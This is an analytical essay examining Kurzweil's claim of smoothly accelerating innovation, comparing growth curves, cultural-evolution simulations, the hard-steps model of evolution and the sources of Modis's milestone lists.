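# Evolutionary accounts of accelerating innovation, and the case against a smooth acceleration

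## The claim that each stage arrives faster than the last

Evolutionary accounts of accelerating innovation treat the history of life, culture and technology as a single process whose major steps come closer together over time. Life was single-celled for billions of years, humans evolved from earlier primates over millions, and farming societies developed computers within about ten thousand years. The best-known version comes from the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who calls it the law of accelerating returns. He attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which evolution uses the products of one stage, such as DNA or brains, to build the next, so the next comes sooner. He expects this to lead, around 2045, to what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

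The idea owes much of its fame to a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which plots some twenty events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by the same factor. The intervals range from two billion years, after the origin of life, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the points lie near a straight line. To show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil added a plot that pools fifteen lists from other people and institutions, and found in it "the same obvious smooth acceleration".

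### Three separate claims

A reader can take three different beliefs away from that line, and it pays to keep them apart.

Kurzweil's appeals to common sense support only the modest claim that recent change is faster than ancient change. He writes that a billion years ago not much happened in a million years, and that fifty thousand years ago not much happened in technology in a thousand years, whereas the Web reached a quarter of the population of the advanced countries within a decade of its inception. All of this would also be true if change had been slow for most of history, then jumped once to a faster pace for a short recent period.

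Smooth acceleration is the claim that the milestone rate, which is one divided by the interval between milestones, has risen along one simple curve through biology, culture and technology. A sudden jump, a long stall, or a curve that fitted the fossils but not the inventions would count against it. The claim also presupposes that a new class of animals and a new kind of machine can be counted in the same unit.

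Kurzweil also extrapolates the curve into the future. He expects the acceleration to continue until nonbiological intelligence comes close to saturating the matter and energy in our part of the universe, using them for computation about as well as physics allows. Some critics object that change must stop accelerating once it outruns human thought. He answers that machines will by then be doing the thinking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, interprets him as claiming to have proved that the Singularity is inevitable. A chart of past events could not prove this. His answer about machines proposes a mechanism, so it needs evidence about machines rather than the dates of the first mammals and the printing press.

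In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) separates three ideas that careful accounts of a singularity combine. These are acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human range. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier ones in cosmic history. Milestone charts are relevant only to the claim of acceleration.

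### Milestones and paradigm shifts

A milestone is an event that a list-maker singles out as a major step in the history of the universe, life or technology. The entries on such a list have little else in common. Kurzweil's chart includes the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans more than 500 million years ago), the class of mammals, upright walking, agriculture and the personal computer. Telephone, electricity and radio share a single point, as do writing and the wheel. Splitting those points would shorten some intervals, and merging the computer with the personal computer would lengthen one.

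Kurzweil calls such an event a "paradigm shift", but he uses the term in several senses. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the most exact one. It defines a paradigm as a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make a more powerful computer, and a paradigm shift as the fundamental change of approach that follows when the method has exhausted its potential. By that definition, the integrated circuit was the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The 2005 book also applies the term to the passage from one epoch to another, such as from DNA to brains, and to every entry on the fifteen lists. The 2001 definition is hard to apply to entries such as the appearance of mammals, where it is unclear what method had exhausted its potential.

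The interval being measured also varies. The charts show the time between one event and the next, but elsewhere Kurzweil measures how long a novelty took to spread, which was about a century for the printing press. The decade given for the Web is also an adoption time. Adoption could speed up while new inventions came no more often than before, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil grants that the rate of paradigm shift is harder to measure than the price of computing, though he thinks the trend holds despite any disagreement over details.

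Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used it for a change within a community of scientists. They share a paradigm, a body of model achievements from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Anomalies accumulate, a crisis follows, and most of the scientists adopt a rival framework, as astronomers did when they moved from Ptolemy to Copernicus. Kurzweil also applies the term to the Cambrian explosion, which involved no scientific community. His argument needs a common scale for comparing shifts and a pattern in how often they occur, but Kuhn doubted that any neutral standard could fully measure a new framework against the old, and he proposed no law about the frequency of revolutions.

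### Three growth curves

Writers on acceleration call nearly anything that speeds up "exponential". They use the word for at least three different curves, which lead to very different futures. Let y be the growing quantity (here the milestone rate), t the date, dy/dt the speed at which y changes, and k a positive constant.

In **exponential growth**, dy/dt = ky, so y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value. The quantity grows by the same percentage each year, so it doubles every 0.69/k years however large it gets, and it is finite at every date.

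In hyperbolic growth, a quantity y grows at a rate proportional to its square, dy/dt = ky², so y = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k. The percentage growth rate is ky, which rises with y. Each doubling takes half of the time left before t*, and therefore half as long as the doubling before it. The formula becomes infinite at t*, the singularity date.

Logistic growth follows the equation dy/dt = ky(1 − y/M), where M is a ceiling. While y is much smaller than M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at y = M/2, then slows toward zero as y approaches M.

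The differences between the three curves can take a long time to appear. In this example, all three start at 1. The exponential doubles every 100 years, the hyperbola has its singularity at year 200, and the logistic has a ceiling of 100 and the same k as the exponential. After 100 years the exponential and the hyperbola are both at 2 and the logistic is at 1.98. After 199 years the hyperbola has reached 200, while the exponential is at 4.0 and the logistic at 3.9. The exponential and the logistic differ clearly only much later. After 1,000 years the exponential has passed 1,000, while the logistic is at 91 and levelling off. An observer with two centuries of rough data could not tell whether growth had a ceiling.

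The choice of axes changes what the eye sees:

| Curve | Linear axes | Semi-log axes (y logarithmic, date linear) | Log-log axes (y against years before an end date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Low for a long time, then steep, never vertical | Straight line | Nearly flat close to the end date, plunging further back |
| Hyperbolic | Low for longer, then vertical at t* | Bends upward, vertical at t* | Straight line, if the end date is t* |
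| Logistic | S-shape | Straight at first, then bends over and levels off | Like the exponential, with a longer flat stretch if growth has already levelled off |

Kurzweil's chart is log-log, so the log-log column applies to it. Taking logarithms of the hyperbola gives log y = log C − log(t* − t), a straight line with a slope of −1. Kurzweil plots the interval, 1/y, which changes the slope to +1 but keeps the line straight. A straight line on his chart therefore indicates a hyperbola, or a closely related curve if the slope differs from 1, whereas an exponential would bend. His axis counts years before the present, so a perfectly straight line would put the singularity date on the day he drew it. If the singularity date were some decades in the future, the most recent intervals should level off instead of continuing down the line.

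In his prose, however, Kurzweil describes exponential growth, writing that the rate of paradigm shift is "right now doubling every decade". The rate cannot have doubled that often for long. Over a thousand years it would have doubled a hundred times, increasing by a factor of about 10³⁰. If milestones now come ten years apart, they would have come about 10³¹ years apart in the year 1000, but the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. By Kurzweil's own figures in the 2001 essay, a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and a few years in 2001, so the time halved only five or six times in the millennium.

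Kurzweil addresses the gap by adding that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. This gives a fourth curve, the double exponential, which climbs faster than an ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. His 2005 book explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which is the hyperbola, but he holds that growth rates will stay finite, though extraordinarily large. He also says that the charts show exponential growth in order and complexity, though neither axis measures them. These descriptions can agree over a few decades, but they cannot all be the one rule that holds from the first cells to the Web.

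### A toy series

A made-up history shows where the confusion comes from. Suppose a milestone falls in year 0, the next comes 1,000 years later, the one after that 500 years later, then 250, and so on, each interval half the one before. The intervals add up to

1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 1,000/(1 − ½) = 2,000 years.

Infinitely many milestones fit in before the year 2000.

| Milestone | Year | Interval to the next | Time left until 2000 |
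|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 1000 | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1500 | 250 years | 500 years |
| 3 | 1750 | 125 years | 250 years |
| 10 | 1998 | about 1 year | about 2 years |
| 20 | last day of 1999 | about 8 hours | about 17 hours |

In every row the interval is half the time left, so the milestone rate is 2/(2000 − t), a hyperbola with C = 2 and t* = 2000. Any shrinkage by a constant ratio gives the same kind of result. If the first interval is a years and each later one is r times its predecessor, with r between 0 and 1, the series ends after a/(1 − r) years. If each interval is only a tenth shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the series still ends, but in year 10,000.

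People call such a series exponential because the interval, 1,000 × (½)ⁿ years, shrinks exponentially with the milestone number n, but in calendar time the series is hyperbolic. For exponential growth in calendar time, the interval has to halve every fixed number of years, as in Kurzweil's ten-year halving, rather than at every milestone. If the interval again starts at 1,000 years but the milestone rate doubles every 500 years, about eleven milestones have passed by the year 2000, the interval is about sixty years, and the rate continues to double every 500 years after that.

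The astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a hyperbolic forecast in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). It predicts great changes of world view in 2021, 2045 and 2051, converging on a limit in 2053. The gaps of 24 and 6 years imply that each gap is a quarter of the one before, and 24 + 6 + 1.5 + … adds up to 32 years, which gives 2053 exactly. No actual history could complete such a series. After twenty steps, the toy world would already have a change on the scale of an industrial revolution every eight hours. The rule therefore has to fail before its own singularity date, but how long before is an open question.

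### How the idea took shape

The historian Henry Adams tried to quantify a law of acceleration early in the twentieth century, but the word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about how accelerating technology and changes in the mode of human life gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, and the sentence gives no date, rate or curve. Kurzweil's 2005 book prints it as von Neumann's own words, drops the part about the mode of human life, and reads into it the idea that progress is exponential. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann does write of an accelerating industrial revolution, but the limit that concerns him is a shortage of geographical and political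 room.

The popular image of this acceleration comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1977 Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Eden describes its biological milestones, from complex cells through vertebrates and mammals to *Homo sapiens*, as showing an accelerating trend. Because the calendar is a linear axis, readers can easily see that the milestones crowd together, but they can't tell by eye whether the crowding follows a rule. Kurzweil announced his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expanded it in the 2001 essay, and in 2005 moved the milestones, Sagan's among them, onto logarithmic axes.

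Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, shifts the emphasis to information technologies. It introduces the law as a statement that these technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The graph in the introduction shows how much computing a dollar has bought since 1939, and Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on it. The graph is a better kind of evidence than a list of milestones, since anyone can check the price and speed of a machine, but it covers about eighty years of one technology. It also fits the earlier theory imperfectly. In 2005 Kurzweil had the price-performance of computing doubling about every year, with the growth rate itself rising, but the 2024 figure is a doubling about every sixteen months. The sequel also explicitly treats the singularity as a metaphor that doesn't involve infinity.

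The book still makes the milestone argument, but in prose. Kurzweil counts around 10 billion years from the first atoms to the first self-replicating molecules on Earth, 2.9 billion from the first life to the first multicellular life, 500 million more until animals walked on land, and another 200 million until the first mammals. Each gap is shorter than the last. The gaps he gives for brains don't shrink every time. He counts over 100 million years from primitive nerve nets to a three-part brain, then 350 to 400 million to a basic neocortex, then 200 million or so to the modern human brain. He nonetheless sees "a distinct acceleration" in the evolution of intelligence. He also keeps the six epochs he described in 2005, in which each stage of the universe uses its way of processing information to create the next, and he still uses them to explain the speed-up.

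## The theory that better information storage speeds up evolution

Kurzweil attributes the shrinking intervals to better ways of storing what evolution produces. Most variations fail, so lasting improvement needs a medium that preserves the few successes and passes them on, which he calls an information backbone. DNA is his main example, and he argues that human methods of recording information have since done the same for technology. If he is right, better storage explains the trend on his chart, and further advances in it should keep shortening the intervals.

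### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil has told this story many times with small changes. One of the fullest short versions is *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, which he wrote for the website Edge. With a few details from his talks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Methods that work persist, and each stage of evolution builds on the methods of the stage before.
2. The first stage took billions of years and produced DNA, a durable record of what had worked.
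3. With DNA in place, animal body plans evolved within a few tens of millions of years, in the Cambrian explosion.
4. Brains, language, writing and computers then repeated the step, each of them a better way to record and manipulate information.
5. Each stage therefore takes less time than the one before.

In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) gave figures for the third premise, saying that the Cambrian explosion went 100 times faster than the evolution of DNA and took 10 or 20 million years. He said body plans then became "a mature technology" and evolution moved on to the brain. In Partisan Review (2002), he also described language as a technology, and as the most important one we have.

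In this account, evolution increases order, which Kurzweil defines as information that fits a purpose. For organisms, that purpose is survival. Order differs from complexity, since a simple theory can fit its purpose better than a complicated one, and from the amount of data, since doubling a file of radiation readings adds no order. But the definition provides no unit of measurement, so nobody can say whether a fish has twice the order of a jellyfish or check whether order grows exponentially. Dates can test only the claim about how long each stage took.

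Two of Kurzweil's supporting arguments apply only to technology. He argues that as computing gets cheaper, companies invest more in improving it, and that this second feedback raises the growth rate itself. He also says that engineers start developing a successor as an old method nears its limit. For instance, transistors were already used in portable radios when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. Both arguments depend on people who can foresee a profit or a limit, and natural selection has no foresight.

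### Genes, brains and writing

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry worked out a more careful theory of the same kind in 1995. They defined "major transitions" mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Their list, much of which appears in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, includes the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the change from RNA to DNA, the eukaryotic cell (the complex kind that makes up animals and plants), sex, multicellular bodies, and human societies. After many of these transitions, units that had once reproduced alone could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as happened to the free-living bacteria whose descendants now power our cells.

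Kurzweil's claim goes beyond this theory. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that a change in the basis of inheritance alters what later lineages can evolve. Chromosomes may have spread because linked genes were efficient and stable, but they later allowed organisms to develop gene networks that separate replicators could not have formed. The theory concerns what becomes possible and doesn't predict when it will happen. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* also stresses that simple and complex levels of life coexist after a transition, rather than the new replacing the old. Bacteria, for example, have remained bacteria despite having had DNA for billions of years.

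Biologists have also moved the theory away from information. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains that a leading approach now keeps only the criterion about new individuals, to make the theory coherent. This excludes sex and language, and Kurzweil's account can hardly do without language. Mills and colleagues add that the framework was never a list of steps toward human intelligence, since it also covers the social colonies of naked mole-rats, which are not part of our ancestry.

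Other writers also made information central to their accounts. Richard Coren's *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998) presents Earth's history as one long growth of information. LePoire gives the clearest schedule in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*. Following Sagan, he distinguishes three phases by where information is stored: in genes from about 5 billion years ago, in brains from about 5 million, and in writing from about 5,000. Each phase begins a thousand times more recently than the last. He divides each into about six subphases, each shorter than the one before by a factor of about three (more exactly the square root of ten, since six such factors multiply to a thousand).

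Much of this regularity comes from the way LePoire assigns dates. All eighteen transitions in his table have dates that are a 5 or a 15 followed by zeros: 1.5 billion years ago for complex cells, 500 million for the Cambrian, 150 million for mammals, 50 million for primates. Rounding dates to a grid gives them the grid's spacing. His starting date, 5 billion years ago, is also before the Earth formed.

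The brain phase is a bigger problem. LePoire dates it to 5 million years ago, referring to the minds of our own ancestors, who passed on learning through social signals, but animals had brains hundreds of millions of years earlier. Kurzweil starts his count with the first nervous systems. If brains date from roughly 500 million years ago, genes are ten times older than brains and brains are a hundred thousand times older than writing, so the phases are no longer separated by a constant factor of a thousand.

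LePoire also predicts a different future from much the same mechanism. He proposes dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]², where y is the share of attainable complexity that history has reached. While y is small, growth is almost hyperbolic and appears to be heading for a singularity. As y approaches 1, growth stops. The percentage growth rate, ky(1 − y)², starts to fall once y passes one third. A theory in which each store of information speeds up the next is therefore compatible with a slowdown. In *Aunger's Law*, Aunger (2004) also names genes, minds and technology as three systems of inheritance, but he describes a different constraint on innovation. He argues that as innovation speeds up, the inertia of the institutions around it also increases, though by less.

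### When the clock starts

In his conversation on Edge, Kurzweil says it took billions of years for a "chaotic swirl of mass and energy" to create DNA. On Earth it probably took far less. Mills and colleagues report that the planet became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago, and that the earliest purported chemical traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old, which leaves 200 to 800 million years for life to begin. To get billions of years, we have to count from the Big Bang, more than nine billion years before Earth formed. Those years reflect how long our star and planet took to form, so they don't show how slowly evolution works without a good record.

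In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil also concedes that RNA came before DNA. RNA is a related molecule that can carry genes too, so evolution already had a way to store information when DNA appeared. No one knows how long the earlier method lasted.

For DNA, Kurzweil counts the time before it appeared, but for the Cambrian he counts only the burst of new body plans, not the wait before it. Life had by then existed for some three billion years and, as far as anyone can tell, had used DNA for most of that time. Counting the wait in both cases gives at most 800 million years for the origin of life and about three billion for animal body plans, which is about four times as long.

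The comparison still fails if only the bursts are counted, because nobody knows how fast DNA evolved once it began to. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* describes the history of life as long stretches of gradual change broken by brief bursts of innovation, with the first cells and the first eukaryotes among the major transitions. The origin of DNA may have been one of these bursts, but rocks more than three billion years old could not show whether it took ten million years or a hundred million.

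*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) describes a slow build-up to the Cambrian. Eukaryotes had left recognisable fossils by about 1.7 billion years ago, the lineages of animals, fungi and algae separated around 800 million years ago, and large, strange creatures called Ediacarans lived for about 60 million years before the Cambrian began. DNA was present throughout, so although it was surely necessary for the Cambrian explosion, it cannot explain the explosion's timing.

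The later biological steps give the theory uneven support. The 2007 talk gives "only millions of years" for higher cognitive functions, but the gaps for brains in Kurzweil's 2024 book are hundreds of millions of years long. The talk traces the difference between humans and other primates to a larger skull, the cerebral cortex and a better thumb, which together involved a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information, a small change to the existing genome. If human ways of life began to change faster afterwards, the reason has to be culture, the store of information that people pass on by teaching and imitation.

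### Copying, forgetting and inventing

The theory is most plausible for culture, and researchers have built models to test it there. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each event, the group invents another simple trait from scratch, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. They set the probability of each outcome and ran the simulation ten times per setting, with 5,000 events in each run. A lower loss rate represents more accurate copying, because earlier modelling had found that a trait's expected lifetime rises exponentially with copying accuracy.

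Complex culture built up only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it became much richer as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. On its own, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and invention from scratch had no significant effect. The threshold at one half is partly a result of the design, since at any higher loss rate traits vanish more often than they appear. But loss remained the most important factor in a separate set of runs that let the four rates vary independently.

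Other work also supports the theory. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a population that already relies on learning from others needs a copying accuracy above 0.85 before social learning and large brains evolve under a wide range of conditions. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which people passed on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets along a chain, and found that improvements accumulated more readily with teaching or language. The threshold's real-world value is uncertain. Lewis and Laland pointed out that no data existed on how accurately any species copies.

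These findings support Kurzweil on the human step, since a modest improvement in copying can be enough to set off accumulation. They don't support a particular curve. To study growth over time, Lewis and Laland assumed that a culture with more traits also has more events per year. They then compared two settings with the same loss rate, 0.4:

| Invention | Combination | Modification | Loss | Number of traits over time |
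|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Levels off at fewer than a hundred |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Grows exponentially into the hundreds |

Only ten simple traits can be invented from scratch, so inventing them soon adds little. Growth then depends on whether combination and modification together outpace loss. They total 0.3 in the culture that levels off and 0.5 in the one that takes off, against losses of 0.4. Cultures that copy equally faithfully can therefore either level off or grow exponentially.

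Kurzweil's chart requires growth faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself must rise. It could rise if a culture gets better at teaching as it learns more. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* observes that deliberate teaching goes together with cultural complexity, and that compulsory schooling emerged as a response to the Industrial Revolution. This is the kind of feedback Kurzweil describes, but it has a limit, because once little knowledge is lost in transmission, better copying can add little more.

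Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, try to explain why archaeologists find steady growth in some records and long standstills that end in sudden gains or losses in others. Their simulation follows the tools known to a population of constant size. "Lucky leaps", such as the first fishing net, occur rarely and at random. Each one can lead to between 1 and 20 related tools, such as a weight to sink the net or a similar net for land animals, which people find far more easily. People can also combine tools, sometimes usefully. The population forgets tools at random, and is more likely to forget a tool that few people know. If it forgets the net, it also loses everything that depended on the net.

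The same model gives quite different histories depending on the settings:

| Setting | Number of tools over time |
|---|---|
| Lucky leaps alone, no forgetting | Straight-line growth on average |
| Lucky leaps with forgetting | Growth that levels off at a number set by population size and the rates of leaps and losses |
| Rare leaps, quick discovery of related tools | Standstills and bursts |
| Ready combination, no forgetting | Exponential growth |
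| A climate that switches between two states | Growth with large, sudden losses |

The team set losses to zero for the exponential run in the table. When the climate changed, they assumed that a tool from one climate had a one in ten chance of being useful in the other, and that tools that weren't useful could disappear after each switch. In the model, knowledge is also easier to lose when it is specialised, for example when only a small group such as shamans knows half of the tools.

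Kolodny and colleagues cite evidence that real populations lost whole suites of skills, including the ability to make tools, clothing and fire, which weakens the premise that methods that work persist. Kurzweil allows for disasters but maintains that even asteroid impacts ultimately deepened the order of life. A better reply is that written records can outlast the few people who understand a technique. That would make losses rarer in literate societies, but it would not turn bursts of innovation into a smooth curve.

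Bursts of innovation have several possible causes, so a burst alone doesn't show that information storage improved. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a follow-up by the same team, looks at innovations that change the parameters of cultural evolution itself. This is close to the feedback Kurzweil describes, but the result is an abrupt shift rather than a smooth acceleration. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations, and more contact between them is enough to produce large bursts.

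Some direct evidence also suggests that innovation comes at two speeds. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 14 years of competitions in which entrants could build on each other's code. They counted 16 successful tweaks of the leading entry for every successful leap. The contests are a good test of how people innovate when copying is nearly perfect, but each was far too short to reveal a law of acceleration.

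### Hard steps and even spacing

Cultural models don't apply to the billions of years before humans existed. For that period, the information theory competes with the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He found it odd that the two times were so close, because the time evolution needs has no obvious connection to how long a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to live on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it never evolves on almost all planets, and where it does evolve, it must do so within the star's lifetime. Carter preferred this second explanation.

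In his view, the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as unlikely to happen in the time available. He first suggested there were one or two, and his candidates were the genetic code and the last advance in the human brain. The model predicts that on planets where every step succeeds, the steps come at even intervals on average, however much they differ in difficulty.

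Suppose a locked chest contains a second locked chest, and a player has one guess a day for five days. Each guess has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the outer lock and, once that is open, a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the inner one. About one player in 100,000 opens both. A winner can open the two locks on any of ten pairs of days, from days 1 and 2 to days 4 and 5. All ten pairs are about equally likely, because each requires one lucky guess at each lock and failures on the other days, which are almost certain anyway. Averaged over the ten pairs, the outer lock opens on day 2 and the inner lock on day 4. So each lock took the winners two days on average, even though the inner one was a hundred times harder to open.

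Watson gives the general formula. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and there are n hard steps, the average date of step number m is

mT/(n + 1).

If Earth stays habitable for ten billion years, as Carter assumed, and there is only one step, that step should come at five billion years on average, close to the 4.5 billion that humans took to appear. Later climate studies cut the estimate of Earth's habitable lifetime to between five and six billion years, because the Sun is getting brighter. With that shorter lifetime, Watson's best fit is four steps, a little over a billion years apart. These figures are averages, and the timing on any one planet can be very different.

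Mills and colleagues compared this prediction with the dates of the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The gaps on Kurzweil's chart shorten steeply over the same period, but his chart also includes mammals, upright walking and other recent steps.

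The match is weak evidence that hard steps come evenly spaced, because researchers chose the events partly for their spacing. Watson and the economist Robin Hanson both required hard steps to be roughly evenly spaced, and Watson sets aside several of the early major transitions partly because they fall too close together.

Even spacing would also be compatible with part of Kurzweil's theory, the idea that better records help. Suppose the outer chest contains a tool that makes the inner lock ten times easier. The chance of opening that lock is now 1 in 1,000 per guess, which is so low that the winners still average two days per lock. Similarly, DNA could have made later steps much more likely without shortening the gaps, as long as those steps stayed hard. The dates therefore count against the conclusion that each stage is shorter, but they can't show whether better records helped.

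### Were the steps unlikely?

Mills and colleagues accept the rough spacing but doubt that any of the steps was improbable. The usual argument is that each step happened only once, but they reply that a step may look unique because other attempts died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the much older merger that gave rise to plants and most algae. Biologists know of only three such species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognise them as a separate instance of the same step.

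The first lineage to succeed may also have blocked the others by taking up the available niches or by changing the planet. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues propose that environmental conditions, rather than luck, delayed each step. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere only 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, after about half of Earth's history, and settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. By this reckoning, humans could not have evolved during the first 91 percent of Earth's history, however good the genetic record was. The case is weaker for animals, because by some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years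 before they appear as fossils. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard steps model.

Their account partly agrees with Kurzweil's first premise, since oxygen produced at one stage made later stages possible. But the oxygen built up in the air rather than in a store of information, and it took a long time to accumulate. Watson estimates that about half a billion years passed between the evolution of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the first lasting rise in oxygen. He allows more than a billion years for the changes that followed the first eukaryotes.

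Watson revises the hard steps model because of these delays instead of giving it up. If no new step can happen during delays that total D years, the average date of the last step becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1). With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three, including the arrival of humans. He suggests oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell as the other steps. Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two accounts, because Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be very rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

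Hanson defends the original model in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the steps could have waited for oxygen or some other condition. But he argues that waiting doesn't explain why the steps are so evenly spread, or why the typical gap is close to the roughly one billion years life on Earth has left. He thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. His challenge is fair, although it rests on a few uncertain dates from one planet.

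Hanson doesn't expect the even spacing to last. If our descendants spread visibly through space, he thinks they will probably do so in far less than a million years, which is too soon for another hard step. On his account, big changes came at a roughly steady pace for about four billion years and sped up only at the end.

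## How the lists of milestones were made

Whether evolution's big steps came evenly or ever faster depends partly on who decides what counts as a step. Kurzweil got all fifteen lists on his pooled chart from the work of the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had gathered them a few years earlier to study how complexity grows.

### Thirteen lists

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (*Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, 2002), Modis explains that the project began when he and some colleagues drew up twenty milestones in a brainstorming session and found that the dates fitted a logistic curve. Critics replied that the group's choice of milestones could be biased. Modis then looked for other people's lists, partly by searching the internet for phrases such as "Major Events in the History of". Many of the results were classroom assignments. He kept twelve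 lists and added one of his own. By then he had already hypothesized that a single law had operated since the Big Bang, an idea he says came to him when he looked at an early set of milestones.

The longest of the twelve lists is Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with 47 entries. Modis took other general timelines from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, an astronomy-education website at the University of Arizona, the biochemist David Nelson, a popular book by the astronomer Jean Heidmann, and a *Scientific American* article by the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list privately. A table from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, covers the history of life. The last three lists cover only primates, mostly our close relatives: a chapter by the anthropologist Phillip Tobias, a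 list compiled from a book edited by Göran Burenhult, and a chart adapted from Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar's *From Lucy to Language*. Modis counts 302 dates in total, but the dated entries in his appendix add up to 283.

The question behind the study was which 25 milestones in the evolution of the universe were the most significant. Only Boyer and Modis set out to answer it. Modis argues that the other authors also answered it by deciding what to list, but that is hard to accept for the three lists about primates. The chart from Johanson and Edgar's book names fourteen members of the human family, from *Ardipithecus ramidus* to *Homo sapiens*. Burenhult's book contributes the "Samburu maxilla", a fossil upper jaw. Anthropologists record such finds because they help to reconstruct a family tree, not because they mark turning points for the universe. The three lists contribute 60 of the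 283 dates, all from the last 60 million years, which is less than half a percent of the time since the Big Bang.

Some of the dates are clearly wrong. The museum's list, for which Modis filled in the exact figures, puts the appearance of anatomically modern humans at 15,000 years ago, later than the European cave paintings in Sagan's list (29,000 years ago). The *Britannica* list dates modern humans to 100,000 years ago, and Burenhult's to 200,000. Heidmann's list puts the invention of writing at 40,000 years ago, while several others put it at 5,000. An eightfold error like this moves a point most of the way from one power of ten to the next on Kurzweil's axes.

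Sagan's list has a different problem. Modis himself remarks that Sagan seems to be reporting what happened in each slot of his calendar, instead of letting the events set the spacing. The calendar fits 15 billion years into one, so a day lasts about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. The list has fifteen entries between 620 million and 41 million years ago, one for each day, and eleven in the last 4,800 years, one for each second. Taken literally, it shows no acceleration within more than half a billion years of animal evolution, or within all of recorded history. It also dates the extinction of the dinosaurs to 120 million years ago, because Sagan mentioned it in the slot for the Cretaceous period and Modis gave each slot a single date.

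### Importance and complexity

Modis wanted to measure complexity, but he could find neither an agreed definition nor a practical unit. He got round this by defining the importance of a milestone as

importance = added complexity × interval to the next milestone.

The idea is that an event matters more if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next big change. He then assumed that all the milestones on a list are equally important. Calling this common importance I, and the interval after a given milestone ΔT, the complexity that the milestone adds is

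ΔC = I/ΔT.

Since I is the same for every milestone, added complexity is the milestone rate multiplied by a constant. It can therefore be calculated from a list of dates, without measuring the complexity of a cell or a city.

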